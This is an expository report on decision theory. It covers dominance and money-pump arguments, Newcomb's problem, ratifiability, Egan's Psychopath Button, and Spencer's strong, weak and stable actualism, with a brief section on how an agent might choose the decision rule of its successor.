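# Money-pump and dominance arguments about decision rules for agents that create their successors

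## Choices that change how they should be judged

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its options, given its beliefs and preferences. The usual method scores each option against them and recommends the one with the highest score. This works well enough as long as the beliefs and preferences stay fixed while the agent decides. But taking an option can be evidence about facts the agent can't change, or it can change the agent's preferences. It can also determine who makes later choices.

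Philosophers have proposed conflicting rules for such cases, and much of the dispute depends on two kinds of argument. A dominance argument is meant to show that a rule picks an option that is worse than some alternative however the facts turn out. A money-pump argument is meant to show that people who follow the rule will, given the right series of offers, pay for something they could have kept for free. Both were developed with an ordinary person in mind, who stays much the same from one choice to the next. It is a separate question what they prove about an agent that can rewrite itself or build its successor.

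Newcomb's problem is the standard case of a choice that gives evidence about the world. Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and named it after William Newcomb, the physicist who thought of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* gives a version with small sums. A game-show contestant may take one of two boxes, L or M. If a predictor foresaw that the contestant would take L, there is $100 in L and $110 in M. If the predictor foresaw M, there is nothing in L and $10 in M. The predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever box the contestant takes, and the choice can't change what is in the boxes. So M always holds exactly $10 more than L, but people who take L usually get $100, while people who take M usually get $10.

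In other cases the choice changes the chooser's preferences rather than the facts. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines someone considering marriage. If they marry, they will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, decide that their own falls short, and prefer to be single. If they stay single, their standards will be less exacting and they will prefer to be married. In Bykvist's opposite case, a philosopher chooses between a job in Oxford and life as a folk fiddler in Sweden, and will come to prefer whichever life they choose.

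In *Tournament Decision Theory*, Podgorski calls the common feature decision-dependence, meaning that something relevant to evaluating the options depends on which option the agent takes. On this view, the trouble that predictors cause in decision theory is one instance of a wider phenomenon that also occurs in ethics.

### The matrix and three ways to read it

A standpoint here means the beliefs and values from which someone judges a set of options. In a decision-dependent case, each option comes with its own standpoint, so fully describing the choice requires a value for every option from every standpoint. Spencer, in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, arranges these values in a square matrix. The entry in row j and column i is the value of option i from the standpoint that comes with choosing option j. Spencer's subject is procreation, where the choice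 helps determine who will exist to have an interest in it, but the layout is general, and Bykvist uses the same grid for one person's possible lives.

Gallow supplies the entries for choices like Newcomb's. Let each K be a state of nature, meaning a way the world might be that the chooser cannot influence (here, what the predictor foresaw). Let D(X & K) be how desirable it is to take option X in state K, and let P(K | Y) be the probability of K given that the chooser takes Y. The value of X to someone who has just chosen Y, and has learned nothing else, is then

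U_Y(X) = Σ_K P(K | Y) · D(X & K)

Someone who has just taken L is 90% sure that the predictor foresaw L. With those probabilities, L is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90, and M is worth 0.9 × 110 + 0.1 × 10 = 100. For someone who has just taken M, the probabilities are reversed, so L is worth 10 and M is worth 20.

| Standpoint | Value of L | Value of M |
|---|---|---|
| Having chosen L | 90 | 100 |
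| Having chosen M | 10 | 20 |

The disputed rules all use these four numbers but differ in which ones they compare. An actualist judges every option from the standpoint of the option actually chosen, and so compares only the numbers in a single row. On this view, a contestant who takes L should compare 90 with 100, and one who takes M should compare 10 with 20. M has the higher number in both cases.

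Under a self-conditional rule every row counts, but only for its own option. The rule permits an option if, from the standpoint that goes with choosing it, no alternative is better. M passes, because 20 beats 10 in M's row. L fails, because 100 beats 90 in L's. (When only the chooser's beliefs vary from row to row, decision theorists call an option that passes this test ratifiable.)

An evidential decision theorist looks only at the diagonal. Evidential decision theory ranks options by how good the chooser would expect things to be on the news that they have taken each one:

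D(X) = Σ_K P(K | X) · D(X & K)

The evidential decision theorist compares options by U_X(X), the value of option X from the standpoint that goes with choosing X. This is 90 for L and 20 for M, so she takes L, even though M is the better box in both rows.

Bykvist's cases distinguish the rules in other ways. In his grids, a positive number means the person favours a life, a negative number means they disfavour it, and zero means they are indifferent. The rows below give the person's attitudes to both lives if they lead the first, and their attitudes to both if they lead the second. The attitude to the first life is always listed first.

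| Case | First row | Second row | Actualist rule | Self-conditional rule | Highest on the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage type | −2, 0 | 8, 6 | whichever life the person does not lead | neither | second |
| Career type | 0, −2 | 6, 8 | whichever life the person leads | both | second |
| Same preference in both lives | 0, −2 | 8, 6 | first | first | second |

When beliefs produce the first two patterns, Gallow calls decisions of the marriage type self-undermining, because each option looks worse than its rival once chosen, and decisions of the career type self-reinforcing. In the marriage type, actualism permits each life only if the person does not lead it. Spencer calls this an elusive permission.

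In the bottom line of the table, as in Newcomb's problem, one option is better in both rows and the other has the higher diagonal entry. Bykvist uses this grid to argue that two natural ideas about well-being contradict each other. The first is that a life is good for someone if and only if they favour it while leading it. By that test the second life is good and the first is not, so the first cannot be better. The second idea is that if someone would prefer one life to another whichever they led, the preferred life is better for them, which makes the first life better. Bykvist keeps the first idea and rejects the second. He thinks that how a person would have felt about a life they never led is irrelevant to how good that life is. In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist (2006) draws the same lesson for what a prudent person should do.

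This amounts to reading the diagonal, as the evidential decision theorist does with the boxes. But someone who takes M in Newcomb's problem need not object. M does better in both rows because an extra $10 is in the boxes whatever anyone feels or believes, and no such fact supports the person's preference for the first life.

The two sorts of case also differ in how safely entries from different rows can be compared. A self-conditional rule needs only the order of the entries within each row, but reading the diagonal means comparing entries across rows. This is harmless in Newcomb's problem, because the contestant wants money to the same degree in both rows and only the probabilities differ. In the marriage case, it assumes that the feelings of the married self and the single self can be measured on one scale. Bykvist calls that assumption controversial and avoids relying on it to derive his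 contradiction.

### Before the choice is made

An actualist who is still deliberating does not yet know which row is theirs. The natural remedy is to average the rows, weighting each by how likely the chooser thinks it is that they will take that option. For choices in which only beliefs vary, the result is a familiar theory. Causal decision theory ranks options by what they are expected to bring about, holding fixed the chooser's beliefs about everything that the choice cannot affect. In a form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to David Lewis, with a close relative in the work of Brian Skyrms, the formula is

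U(X) = Σ_K P(K) · D(X & K)

It differs from the evidential formula in one place only: the probability of K is the chooser's present one, not the probability given that they take X. Now, the present probability of K is itself an average over the options, P(K) = Σ_Y P(K | Y) · P(Y). Put that into the formula, add up over the states first, and what remains is

U(X) = Σ_Y P(Y) · U_Y(X)

So the causal value of an option is the average of its column, weighted by the chooser's probabilities of taking each option. Let p be the contestant's probability of taking L. Then L is worth 90p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 80p, and M is worth 100p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 80p. Both values increase with p, but M is always worth 10 more than L.

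In a self-undermining choice, the weights do affect which option has the higher average. If we assume that the rows of the marriage grid share a scale, the first life averages 8 − 10p and the second 6 − 6p, where p is now the probability of choosing the first. The first life has the higher average when p is below one half and the lower average when p is above it, so the life the person is more likely to choose has the lower average.

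Causal decision theorists do not usually call themselves actualists. This report groups the two views together by convention, based on a parallel that Spencer draws in a footnote. Some options have the highest causal expected value only because the chooser is confident of not taking them, much as a moral option can be best only from the standpoint of someone who did something else. But actualism in ethics judges options by what the agent in fact does, while causal decision theory judges them by what the agent currently expects to do. The two readings of the matrix are guaranteed to match only when the agent is certain of its choice.

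### Choices in sequence

Money-pump arguments concern several choices in a row, usually drawn as a decision tree. Each point of choice, or node, branches into the options available there, and each branch leads to an outcome or another node. A plan specifies what to do at every node the chooser may reach.

The classic example involves cyclic preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes someone choosing between coffee with one lump of sugar (A), two lumps (B) or three (C). They can't taste a difference of one lump, so they prefer the coffee with less sugar when that is the only difference. They can taste the difference between one lump and three, and they prefer the sweeter coffee. So they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. They start with A and are offered C for A, then B for C, then A⁻ for B, where A⁻ is A together with the loss of a small sum. Since they prefer A to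 B, they should also prefer A⁻ to B if the sum is small enough. If they judge each offer by itself, they accept all three and end up having paid for the coffee they started with.

Looking at whole plans doesn't help if the chooser never asks whether they will keep to them. Suppose they decide at the start that B is an acceptable result and plan to stop after the first two swaps. When the third offer comes, they take it because they prefer A⁻ to B. This is a failure of dynamic consistency, because the chooser no longer approves of a plan they approved at the start, although they have learned nothing new.

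Gustafsson thinks this version of the argument is weak. The victim has to know the whole series of offers in advance, since losing money to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. But a victim who knows the series can look ahead. Foresighted choice means predicting what later choosers will do and picking the present option that is best given that prediction. Backward induction does this by starting from the last node, where the coffee drinker would swap B for A⁻. Accepting B at the second offer would therefore lead to A⁻, and since they prefer C to A⁻, they would refuse. Accepting C at the first offer then means keeping C, which they prefer to A, so they swap once and pay nothing.

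A different order of offers makes the foresighted chooser lose money too. In what Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump, the request for money comes first, and accepting any offer ends the series.

| Node | If the chooser accepts | If the chooser refuses | Foresighted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A⁻ | go to node 2 | accept, since A⁻ is preferred to B |
| 2 | B | go to node 3 | accept, since B is preferred to C |
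| 3 | C | keep A | accept, since C is preferred to A |

At node 3 the chooser would take C. Refusing at node 2 would therefore lead to C, so they would take B there, which they prefer. Refusing at node 1 would then lead to B, and they prefer A⁻ to B, so they accept A⁻ at node 1. They have paid to end up with A⁻ when they could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

The order matters for another reason. Gustafsson also discusses a pump in which the exploiter repeats an offer after a refusal. It too defeats a foresighted chooser, but only if the chooser expects to act rationally at nodes they could reach only by making a mistake. It seems hard to justify requiring that expectation, since a person who has just made a mistake has some reason to doubt what they will do next. In the upfront version, each choice that backward induction recommends ends the series, so the argument needs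 the chooser to be rational, and to trust their own rationality, only at nodes they can reach without making a mistake.

Backward induction relies on what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the assumption that how the options at a node should be judged depends only on what the chooser can still reach from that node. A resolute chooser rejects this assumption, adopting the best plan at the start and carrying it out even where a fresh choice would depart from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) lists David Gauthier and Edward McClennen among the defenders of resolute choice. A resolute coffee drinker can plan three refusals, and at node 3 will turn down C and keep A despite preferring C, because that was the plan.

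With circular preferences, it is not obvious which plan is best, because for every outcome there is another that the chooser prefers. One rule that Gustafsson considers excludes an outcome X if the chooser prefers some alternative Y to X and also prefers Y to everything they prefer X to. The rule excludes A⁻ but keeps A, B and C. If the chooser picks a plan by this rule and carries it out, they never pay.

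### Successors, and two kinds of self-consistency

Backward induction requires a prediction of what will happen at each later node, and the method is the same whether or not the present chooser will be the one choosing there. Schwarz argues in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* that a single human chooser directly controls only the present choice, and should treat their own future acts as they would treat someone else's. A successor, in this sense, is whoever makes the later choices: the same agent at a later time, a modified version of that agent, or a new agent that the first one has built.

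For an agent that can modify itself or build another, choosing a successor is one more option in its decision tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from Derek Parfit, in which a robber threatens to shoot Moe's children unless Moe opens his safe. Moe thinks the robber will probably kill them all even if he obeys, so as to leave no witnesses. He takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, and begins to beg the robber to carry out the threat. Threats no longer have any effect on him, so the robber's only sensible course is to leave. By taking the drug, Moe chooses a temporary successor precisely because he would not share its judgement.

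Making such a successor is different from being resolute. Schwarz describes committing in advance as turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the act without deciding. A resolute chooser still decides at the later node, and does so according to the plan.

Once an agent can choose the rule that its successor will follow, "self-consistent" can mean two things. It can describe an option that is still best from the standpoint that comes with choosing it, or a rule that an agent would pick for its successor when using that same rule to decide.

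In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theory can recommend one act to the contestant and a different act for the contestant's successor. It tells the contestant to take M, and once the contestant has chosen M, it is still the better box, by $20 to $10. But suppose the contestant can fix the successor's rule before the predictor makes any prediction, and the predictor goes by that rule. The choice of rule then affects what goes into the boxes. A successor that will take L can expect $90 and one that will take M can expect $20, so a causal decision theorist should want a successor that takes L. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the orthodox reply for Nozick's original version, in which the act corresponding to L is to take one box and leave the other. Causal decision theorists can hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box and still irrational to take one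 box when the time comes. An evidential decision theorist is in the opposite position. They would take L and choose a successor that does the same, but once they have chosen L, M is the better box, by $100 to $90.

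## The case for judging from the standpoint the chooser actually has

Causal decision theorists think the contestant in Newcomb's problem should take M, and their main argument does not depend on how reliable the predictor is. The boxes are already full, and M holds $10 more than L whatever the prediction was. One option state-wise dominates another if it is better in every state of nature. The argument needs only one further premise, that nobody should choose a dominated option.

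State-wise dominance also settles the comparison in every row of the matrix. From the standpoint of someone who has just chosen Y, the gap between the two boxes is

U_Y(M) − U_Y(L) = Σ_K P(K | Y) · [D(M & K) − D(L & K)]

Each bracket equals 10 and the probabilities add up to 1, so the gap is 10 whatever Y is. The same reasoning works for any dominated option, because no set of probabilities can make the sum negative if every bracket is positive. This is why the actualist and self-conditional rules both favour M. Only the evidential decision theorist, who compares entries from different rows, takes the dominated box.

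Evidentialists will point out that people who take L usually leave richer. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, accept this about Newcomb's problem but say causal decision theorists regard it as a red herring. Those who take M mostly find less money in the boxes, but each would have had $10 less by taking L.

The argument is no reason to prefer the actualist rule to the self-conditional one, since both select M. Gallow states the common ground as a principle called Minimal CDT, which requires choosing one of two options if it is better than the other in both rows. Gallow rejects the orthodox form of causal decision theory but accepts this principle, as do Spencer and Podgorski. Minimal CDT goes slightly further than state-wise dominance, because an option can be better in both rows but worse in some state that is improbable from both standpoints.

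### Oliver and the boxes

Gallow illustrates the dispute with a story. An evidentialist plays Newcomb's game for a poor orphan called Oliver, who will get whatever money she wins. Oliver can look into the boxes and give advice, but he can't say what he sees. He asks her to choose M, as he would no matter what the boxes contained, but she takes L.

The producers now offer to let Oliver tell her what the boxes contain. She refuses because she knows that if she learned the contents, she would take M, whatever they were. At present she values the news that she takes M at 20 and the news that she takes L at 90. The producers then threaten to take $60 from Oliver, the boy she is trying to help, unless she listens. Refusing is now worth 90 − 60 = 30 to her, which is still more than 20, so she lets them take the money. She would do the same for any sum below $70.

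Gallow thinks no rational agent would behave like this. The evidentialist knows that the information isn't misleading and that listening would be free. She also knows that, once better informed, she would wish she had chosen M.

She can defend herself with the same figures. Evidentialists who refuse to listen leave their Olivers with $30 on average, while those who listen leave them with $20. A causal decision theorist will reply by separating the two states:

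| What the predictor foresaw | Oliver's total if she refuses to listen and takes L | Oliver's total if she listens and takes M |
|---|---|---|
| L | $40 | $110 |
| M | −$60 | $10 |

Her refusal costs Oliver $70 in each state. The story therefore relies on the same premise as the original argument, and an evidentialist who was unmoved by a $10 difference in every state has no new reason to change her mind at $70. But the story makes her position less comfortable, because Oliver can see the facts she can't affect, and whichever way they turn out, he would want her to choose differently.

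### When some combinations are impossible

Dominance reasoning assumes that every option could be combined with every state. Sandgren and Williamson discuss an example of Arif Ahmed's in which this assumption fails. A chooser must take one of two bets on P, a proposition about the past state of the universe and its laws. If P is true, the first bet pays $10 and the second pays $2. If P is false, the second bet loses $10 and the first does better, so the first bet dominates.

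But the chooser also knows that the past and the laws determine that they take the second bet if P is true and the first if P is false. They therefore cannot win the $10 prize. Anyone who takes the second bet wins $2, and anyone who takes the first gets at most $1.

Sandgren and Williamson conclude that the second bet is the right one. They propose that a chooser should give no weight to any combination of option and state that would violate the actual laws of nature. In ordinary cases, where the chooser takes every combination seriously, their theory agrees with causal decision theory, and it still implies that the contestant in Newcomb's problem should take the dominant option.

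The example counts equally against the self-conditional rule, since the first bet is better in both rows. It shows that the dominance argument needs a restriction, but the restriction does not affect Gallow's game, where all four combinations are possible because the predictor is wrong 10% of the time.

### Counting only actual people

An argument for the actual standpoint in particular needs a basis other than dominance. In ethics, that basis is the person-affecting intuition, which Spencer states as the claim that nothing can be better or worse unless it is better or worse for actual people. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* explains the intuition's appeal with an example in which someone could create a happy person, Eve, by pressing a button. If nobody presses it, Eve never exists, so nobody has let her down and there can be no "ghostly" complaint on her behalf.

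In the 2007 paper *Voices From Another World*, Caspar Hare gave the name "strong actualism" to the view that the moral status of every option depends on how good its outcome is for the people who actually exist, compared with the alternatives. Hare rejects the view. Spencer wants to save part of it and divides it into three tenets.

The first, Perspectival Pareto, fills in the matrix. Each row corresponds to choosing a particular option. Within a row, one option has a higher value than another if it is better for someone who exists given that choice and worse for nobody who does. Two options have equal value if they are equally good for everyone who exists given that choice. Spencer adds the condition that other things are appropriately equal, to leave room for rights, desert and equality.

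The second tenet is Comparability, the claim that a happy life is better for the person who leads it than never existing, and that never existing is better for a person than a miserable life. Many philosophers dispute this. If never existing would have been better for an actual miserable person, then it seems it would still have been better for them if they had never existed. Yet nothing can be better for someone who doesn't exist. Spencer rejects the first step by analogy with preferences. A living person can prefer never to have been born, even though they would then have had no preferences. Spencer thinks the same is true of interests.

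The third tenet, Maximization, makes the view actualist. An option is permissible if and only if no alternative has a higher value in the row of the option actually chosen.

Spencer applies these tenets to two choices. In Joy or Nothing, we decide whether to create Joy, who would certainly be happy. In Misery or Nothing, we decide whether to create Misery, who would certainly be miserable. Neither choice affects anyone else.

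| Case | If we create the person | If we do not |
|---|---|---|
| Joy or Nothing | creating Joy is obligatory | both options are permissible |
| Misery or Nothing | not creating Misery is obligatory | both options are permissible |

The top line fits the common belief that people do nothing wrong by not having a happy child. If we create Joy, she exists, and creating her was better for her and worse for nobody. If we don't, the two options are equally good for everyone who exists. So we are obligated to create Joy only if we do create her, which means nobody ever violates the obligation.

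Spencer thinks this also matches how we should feel afterwards. People who have created Joy should be glad they did and think that not creating her would have been a mistake, while people who haven't should feel neither regret nor gladness. For this reason, Spencer prefers the actual standpoint here to the self-conditional rule (which Hare calls weak actualism), under which not creating Joy is permissible even if we do create her.

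The bottom row of the table is harder to accept. A strong actualist can say that anyone who creates Misery acts wrongly, because Misery then exists and is worse off for it. But if no one creates her, creating her would not have been worse for anyone who exists, so it would have been permissible. This permission is elusive because it would disappear if anyone acted on it.

Even if such a permission does no harm because nobody can use it, as a strong actualist might say, the view also misdescribes people who decide not to create Misery. They seem to have done what they were obliged to do, but a strong actualist has to say that they merely took one of two acceptable options. Spencer points out that creating Misery looks like a bad choice in retrospect whether or not we made it.

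One possible repair is to count the misery of people who never exist against creating them, while still ignoring their happiness. Spencer finds the distinction between positive and negative value mysterious, and can't see why only one of them should be restricted to actual people.

Spencer's next case is a choice between creating Misery and creating Moremisery, whose life would be even worse. Suppose we create Misery, so that she exists and Moremisery doesn't. It would have been better for Misery if we had created Moremisery instead, so a strong actualist must say that we ought to have done so. Spencer is sure that this verdict is false, but isn't sure whether we are obliged to create Misery or whether both options are wrong.

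### Weak dilemmas

The most serious objection to strong actualism uses a case called Misery or Equalmisery. We must create one of two people whose lives would be equally bad, and our choice affects nobody else.

Suppose we create Misery. By Comparability, it would have been better for her never to have existed, and creating Equalmisery instead would have been worse for nobody who exists. By Perspectival Pareto, creating Equalmisery has the higher value in this row, so by Maximization it is the only permissible option. Now suppose we create Equalmisery. The same steps, with the names exchanged, make creating Misery the only permissible option. So whichever of the two we create, the only permissible option was to create the other.

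Spencer calls this a weak dilemma, a choice in which some option is permissible but none would be permissible if chosen. Spencer quotes a passage from *Violations of Normative Invariance* (Bykvist 2007), which describes people in this position as "damned if you do, damned if you don't".

Spencer thinks there is a strong case that Misery or Equalmisery is an ordinary moral dilemma, in which every option is wrong. Whichever person we create is much worse off, and nobody is better off, whereas choosing which of two innocent people will suffer a terrible fate at least benefits the one who is spared.

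But a strong actualist can't say that every option is wrong, because on that view the unchosen option is always right. So we know in advance that there will be a right option and that we won't take it. We can't do better by changing our minds, since the right option would then change too.

Bykvist argues that it is not paradoxical in itself for what is permissible to depend on what the agent does. John Broome dismisses the idea as "quite implausible", and the practical worry behind his complaint is that a theory is of little help in deciding if I have to know what I will do before I can work out what I ought to do. Spencer agrees with Bykvist and accepts this dependence in Joy or Nothing, where an option can be permissible only if chosen. But Spencer rejects any permission that disappears when someone acts on it. The proposed replacement, stable actualism, keeps the actual standpoint but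 rules such permissions out.

### The Psychopath Button

Causal decision theorists have a similar problem, made prominent by a case that Andy Egan published in 2007. Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would rather live alongside them than die. He is confident that he isn't a psychopath and that only a psychopath would press the button.

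In one version of the case, a predictor who is right 90% of the time has predicted whether Paul will press. If the predictor predicted that he would press, pressing kills him, which is worth −100. If the predictor predicted that he would refrain, pressing kills only the psychopaths, which is worth 20. Refraining is worth 0 either way. So pressing is worth 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 20 = −88 to someone who has just pressed, and 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 20 = 8 to someone who has just refrained.

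| Standpoint | Value of pressing | Value of refraining |
|---|---|---|
| Having pressed | −88 | 0 |
| Having refrained | 8 | 0 |

Neither option dominates, because pressing is better in one state and worse in the other. The choice is self-undermining in Gallow's sense, since each option looks worse than the other once Paul has chosen it. An evidentialist compares −88 for pressing with 0 for refraining, and so refrains.

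For a causal decision theorist, whether Paul should press depends on how likely he thinks he is to do so. If that probability is q, pressing is worth −88q + 8(1 − q) = 8 − 96q, which is more than 0 whenever q is below 1/12. So if Paul is almost certain he will refrain, he should press, even though once he has pressed he should be 90% sure he has killed himself.

Spencer treats this case as parallel to the moral ones. But in Misery or Equalmisery neither option was better, whereas here most people think that Paul clearly ought to refrain. The causal decision theorist's advice to him seems bad as well as odd. In a 2016 paper on self-reinforcing and self-frustrating decisions, Hare and Brian Hedden argue more generally against theories on which what people ought to do can depend on what they believe they will do.

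Some philosophers deny that the case refutes causal decision theory. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019) grants that the recommended act seems absurd and almost certainly leads to Paul's death, but still defends the theory. Bales (2020) argues that Egan's objection fails if a particular view of an agent's options is combined with an account of intentions like Michael Bratman's.

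Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if the familiar Newcomb cases don't refute causal decision theory, Egan's cases don't either. This is little comfort to causal decision theorists, since Ahmed defends evidential decision theory. But it challenges anyone who takes M in Newcomb's problem and still thinks Paul should refrain. The obvious reason to refrain is that pressing would be very bad news, but taking M is bad news too, so they need some other reason. The self-conditional rule doesn't supply one, because refraining also fails its own test, by 8 to 0.

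### Deliberating until beliefs settle

James Joyce replies in *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory* (2012) that Paul isn't yet entitled to act on his initial probabilities. When Paul works out that pressing has the higher expected value, he learns something about what he is likely to do. That is evidence about what the predictor foresaw, and he can take it into account without giving anything up. On Joyce's view, he should revise his beliefs about his own act, recalculate, and repeat this until recalculating would change nothing.

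Suppose Paul starts with a 1% probability of pressing. Pressing is then worth 8 − 0.96 = 7.04, so he becomes more inclined to press. If the probability reaches 50%, pressing is worth −40 and he becomes less inclined. If each revision is small enough, the probability settles at 1/12, where the two options are equally good. He then thinks there is a 1/6 chance that the predictor foresaw him pressing, since 0.9 × 1/12 + 0.1 × 11/12 = 1/6. Pressing is therefore worth −100 × 1/6 + 20 × 5/6 = 0, the same as refraining.

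This reply largely answers Egan. A causal decision theorist no longer has to tell Paul to press just because he initially thought he wouldn't. The reply also doesn't change the causal verdict in Newcomb's problem. M is worth $10 more than L at every probability, so further deliberation only makes the contestant more confident of taking M.

It does not settle what Paul should do once his beliefs have stopped moving. Both options are then worth 0, so Joyce allows him to pick either, including pressing. Anyone who thought it irrational to press will object to this permission as well as to the original advice. Paul also cannot act on a probability of 1/12. He has to press or refrain, and whichever he does, he will then think the other would have been better, by 8 if he refrains and by 88 if he presses. On Joyce's view, the larger loss from pressing gives him no reason to refrain.

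## The case for judging each option on the supposition that it is chosen

Paul can foresee that, whether he presses the button or refrains, he will then think the other option would have been better. A self-conditional rule uses such forecasts, and permits an option only if someone who had just chosen it would think no alternative better.

Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea into decision theory in 1983, in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*. The first edition had set out a form of evidential decision theory, but Newcomb's problem convinced him that it sometimes picks the wrong act, and he wanted a correction that would fit inside his system. He proposed that an agent should judge an act by the probabilities she thinks she would have if she had finally decided on it. An act is ratifiable if it comes out best by those probabilities. In Newcomb's problem, only M is ratifiable.

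### What a ratifiable choice guarantees

Jeffrey's wording was informal. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives a precise definition, essentially the same as one that William Harper had already proposed. In the notation of the matrix, an act A is ratifiable if and only if

U_A(A) ≥ U_A(B) for every alternative B.

The left-hand side is A's evidential value, since it lies on the diagonal. The right-hand side is the value B has for someone who has chosen A, rather than B's evidential value, U_B(B). To calculate that value, the agent needs a list of states that her act can't influence, and drawing up the list takes causal judgment. This is a concession, because Jeffrey had built his original system to do without causal notions. As Skyrms points out, someone who already has the list could simply rank acts by their causal expected value.

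Skyrms thinks the doctrine that agents should choose ratifiable acts is clearly correct in one sense. By definition, if an agent carries out a ratifiable act and learns only that she has done so, the act has the highest causal expected value by her new beliefs. Skyrms also proves a version for agents whose beliefs change in more complicated ways as they deliberate. He assumes that the probability of each state given each act changes continuously, and that the act finally chosen stays ratifiable for some time right up to the moment of choice. If a rival act were better at that moment, then by continuity it would also have been better shortly beforehand, on the supposition that the agent takes the act she in fact takes. This would contradict the assumption that her act was ratifiable throughout that time.

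On a bolder version of the doctrine, evidential and causal decision theory must agree at the moment of action, because an agent who is sure what she will do has nothing left to learn from doing it. Skyrms tests this with a case called the Nice Demon, in which the agent is certain that a demon has correctly predicted which of two acts she will take. She gets 1 if she takes the first act and the demon predicted it, 2 if she takes the second and the demon predicted that, and nothing if the prediction was wrong.

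The evidential values of the two acts are therefore 1 and 2, and they stay the same as long as her beliefs are coherent. (If she later gave some probability to a mistaken prediction, a bettor could get a bet on a mistake from her now for nothing and sell it back to her then at a profit.) Now suppose she settles on the first act. She is then sure that the demon predicted it, so causal decision theory gives the second act a value of zero and ranks the first higher. Evidential decision theory still ranks the second act higher. Skyrms concedes that a defender of the bolder version might deny that an ideally rational agent could start out with such beliefs.

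Both acts in this example are ratifiable, although one pays twice as much as the other. Skyrms's proof therefore guarantees only that the agent won't prefer an alternative once she has chosen, and she may still have chosen the smaller prize.

A proof by Skyrms gives a separate reason to expect rational agents to choose ratifiable acts. Suppose an agent knows that she will receive some information, update on it, and take whichever act then has the highest causal expected value, and knows how she would break ties. She must already be certain that she will take a ratifiable act. Any act A is best given each thing she might learn that would lead her to take it. So A is also best given that one of those things is true, which for her amounts to being best given that she takes A. Skyrms finds the same reasoning in the economist Robert Aumann's work on games between players who know one another to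 be rational.

The proof does not show that a ratifiable act always exists. In the Mean Demon, the agent loses 50 if the demon correctly predicts that she will take the first act, and 100 if it correctly predicts that she will take the second. She would lose nothing if the demon were wrong, but she is certain that it is right. Whichever act she supposes she will take, the other looks better. An agent in this position can't have all the self-knowledge that the proof assumes. Skyrms suggests that if she foresees this, she may as well ignore ratifiability and take the act with the highest current expected value.

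### Weak and stable actualism

Spencer lists Harper and Egan among the philosophers who have used the test to strengthen causal decision theory. On their proposal, an option with the highest expected value is permissible only if it would still have the highest expected value given that it is chosen. Spencer wants a similar condition in ethics, where the standpoints differ in who exists rather than in what the chooser believes.

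Let M(j) be the set of options with the highest value in row j of the matrix, and let a be the option actually chosen.

| View | Which options are permissible |
|---|---|
| Strong actualism | every option i that is in M(a) |
| Weak actualism | every option i that is in M(i) |
| Stable actualism | every option i that is in both M(a) and M(i), if there are any |

Spencer calls the weak actualist's principle Self-Conditional Maximization and the stable actualist's principle Stable Maximization. If no option is in both sets, stable actualism gives no verdict.

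| Case | Weak actualism | Stable actualism |
|---|---|---|
| Joy or Nothing | both options are permissible | if we create Joy, creating her is obligatory; if we don't, both options are permissible |
| Misery or Nothing | not creating Misery is obligatory | not creating Misery is obligatory |
| Misery or Moremisery | neither option is permissible | no verdict |
| Misery or Equalmisery | neither option is permissible | no verdict |

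In Misery or Nothing, both views avoid strong actualism's mistake, because creating Misery doesn't have the highest value in its own row.

Weak actualists think that not creating Joy is permissible whatever we do, while stable actualists think it is permissible only if we don't create her. People who decide not to have a happy child do nothing wrong on either view, so the disagreement matters only for what we say about people who did create Joy. Weak actualists think that not creating her would have been just as permissible. Spencer replies that Joy exists, that she would have been worse off, and that nobody would have gained.

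Spencer's other evidence is the gladness that people should feel after creating Joy. A weak actualist can accept the gladness but deny that it shows anything about permission. Spencer acknowledges that Elizabeth Harman and Kieran Setiya have argued that an act can warrant gladness without being permissible. Since the disagreement never affects whether anyone acts wrongly, little besides such feelings could settle it, and they don't seem decisive.

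### Permissions that nobody could use

Stable actualism might look like strong actualism with an extra clause to remove the bad results. Spencer defends the clause with a general argument that elusive permissions are impossible. It has three premises:

- **Stability.** If some fact makes it permissible for an agent to choose an option, that fact would still have obtained if the agent had chosen the option.
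- **Necessitation.** If some fact makes an option permissible, then that fact necessitates the permission.
- **Derivative Elusive Permissions.** For every elusive permission, there is some fact that makes the option permissible.

The premises imply that there can't be any elusive permissions, which are permissions that someone would lose by acting on them. If someone had one, then by the third premise some fact would give them that permission. By Stability, that fact would still obtain if they acted on the permission, and by Necessitation they would then still have the permission, so it wouldn't be elusive.

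The third premise is hard to dispute. Spencer thinks that all permissions derive from something. Even a philosopher who accepts some basic permissions would struggle to explain why a basic permission should depend on what the agent chooses. Strong actualists don't need to deny the premise, since they say exactly what makes creating Misery permissible when nobody creates her.

Spencer supports Necessitation by appealing to the widely accepted view that whatever grounds a fact also necessitates it. Someone might object that ordinary permissions come with conditions. An invitation permits me to enter a house unless the host has withdrawn it, so the invitation alone doesn't guarantee the permission. A strong actualist could say, similarly, that we have a standing permission to create people, which we lose if we create someone with a complaint. Spencer can reply that the full ground of a permission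 includes the absence of anything that would cancel it. This reply saves Necessitation but shifts the objection to Stability, because the absence of a complaint is part of that ground, and there would be a complaint if we created Misery.

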